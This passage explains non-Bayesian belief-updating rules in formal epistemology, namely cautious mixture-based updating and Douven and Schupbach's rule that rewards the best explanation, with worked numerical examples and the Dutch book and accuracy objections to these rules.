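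Bervoets and colleagues prove a general version. The agent's predictions converge to the mixture of her theories that is closest to the truth in KL divergence, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the closest single theory. If one of the theories is true, both agents learn it. If γ stays constant, the agent's belief keeps moving, but for small γ it spends most of its time near the closest mixture.

An agent who follows Grether's rule with a constant exponent below 1 on the likelihood also underreacts, but on the scale of log odds. Each head still counts as much as each tail, so she becomes certain of the 75% theory too, only more slowly. The statisticians' remedy of giving the evidence less weight therefore doesn't have the same benefit here.

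Better predictions don't always mean better beliefs about the state. Suppose a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state, but the agent thinks it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% of the time in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious agent ends up giving the true state probability 7/24. If the agent instead thinks the signal appears 90% of the time in the true state and 10% in the other, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state and the cautious agent ends up giving it probability 17/24.

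A Bayesian could match the cautious agent's predictions by adding every mixture of her theories to her prior. In the coin example this means allowing any bias between 25% and 75%, which is easy. It may not be easy with many theories or complicated ones, but the cautious rule gets the same result in the long run without the extra theories.

### Rewarding the best explanation

Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, defend rules that give extra credit to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Under one rule, the agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, then adds a bonus to the best explanation before rescaling. When the car clicks, the mechanic's products are 0.300 for the battery, 0.280 for the starter and 0.005 for the pump. If she thinks a failed starter explains the noise best and gives it a bonus of 0.1, she ends with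 0.44 for the battery and 0.55 for the starter, whereas Bayes' rule would have kept the battery slightly ahead.

There is some evidence that people do this. In an experiment by Schupbach, 26 people watched ten balls come out of one of two urns. After each draw, they rated how well each urn explained the balls so far and gave a probability. The Bayesian probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the probabilities people gave, and adding the ratings raised this to 90%.

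Douven and Schupbach also defend these rules as rational. They argue that whether an agent is open to a Dutch book depends on both her updating rule and her rule for accepting bets, so a non-Bayesian who accepts bets by a different rule can be safe. They add that a small risk of exploitation may be worth taking if the updating rule has other advantages. In Douven's simulations of coins with unknown biases, agents using the bonus rule gave the true bias a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayesians did. That could let a scientist publish earlier or a trader buy a promising share before Bayesians do.

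The main reply is that an agent who becomes confident sooner than Bayes' rule allows will be confident before the evidence justifies it. Suppose a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with even prior odds. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives the 75% theory a probability of 0.90. An agent who adds a bonus of 0.25 to the better explanation after each flip reaches 0.95. If a ticket that pays 1 if the 75% theory is true costs 0.92, she buys it now, while the Bayesian waits for more evidence. But if the prior odds are right, the theory is true in only 90% of such cases, so she loses 0.02 on average. By Brown's theorem, acting sooner cannot make up for such losses on average, as long as the prior is right and the payoffs include the benefit of acting early.

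Douven and Schupbach concede that Bayes' rule may be uniquely best at minimising expected inaccuracy. They reply that this is only one aim, and that an agent might reasonably prefer to reach a high probability for the truth quickly, even if her probabilities are less precise as a result. These aims do differ, but the trader is a poor illustration because she cares about profit. The bonus is easier to defend when the true hypothesis tends to explain the evidence better than an agent's prior and likelihoods allow for. It then partly corrects the error in her prior, much as caution helps someone whose theories are all false.
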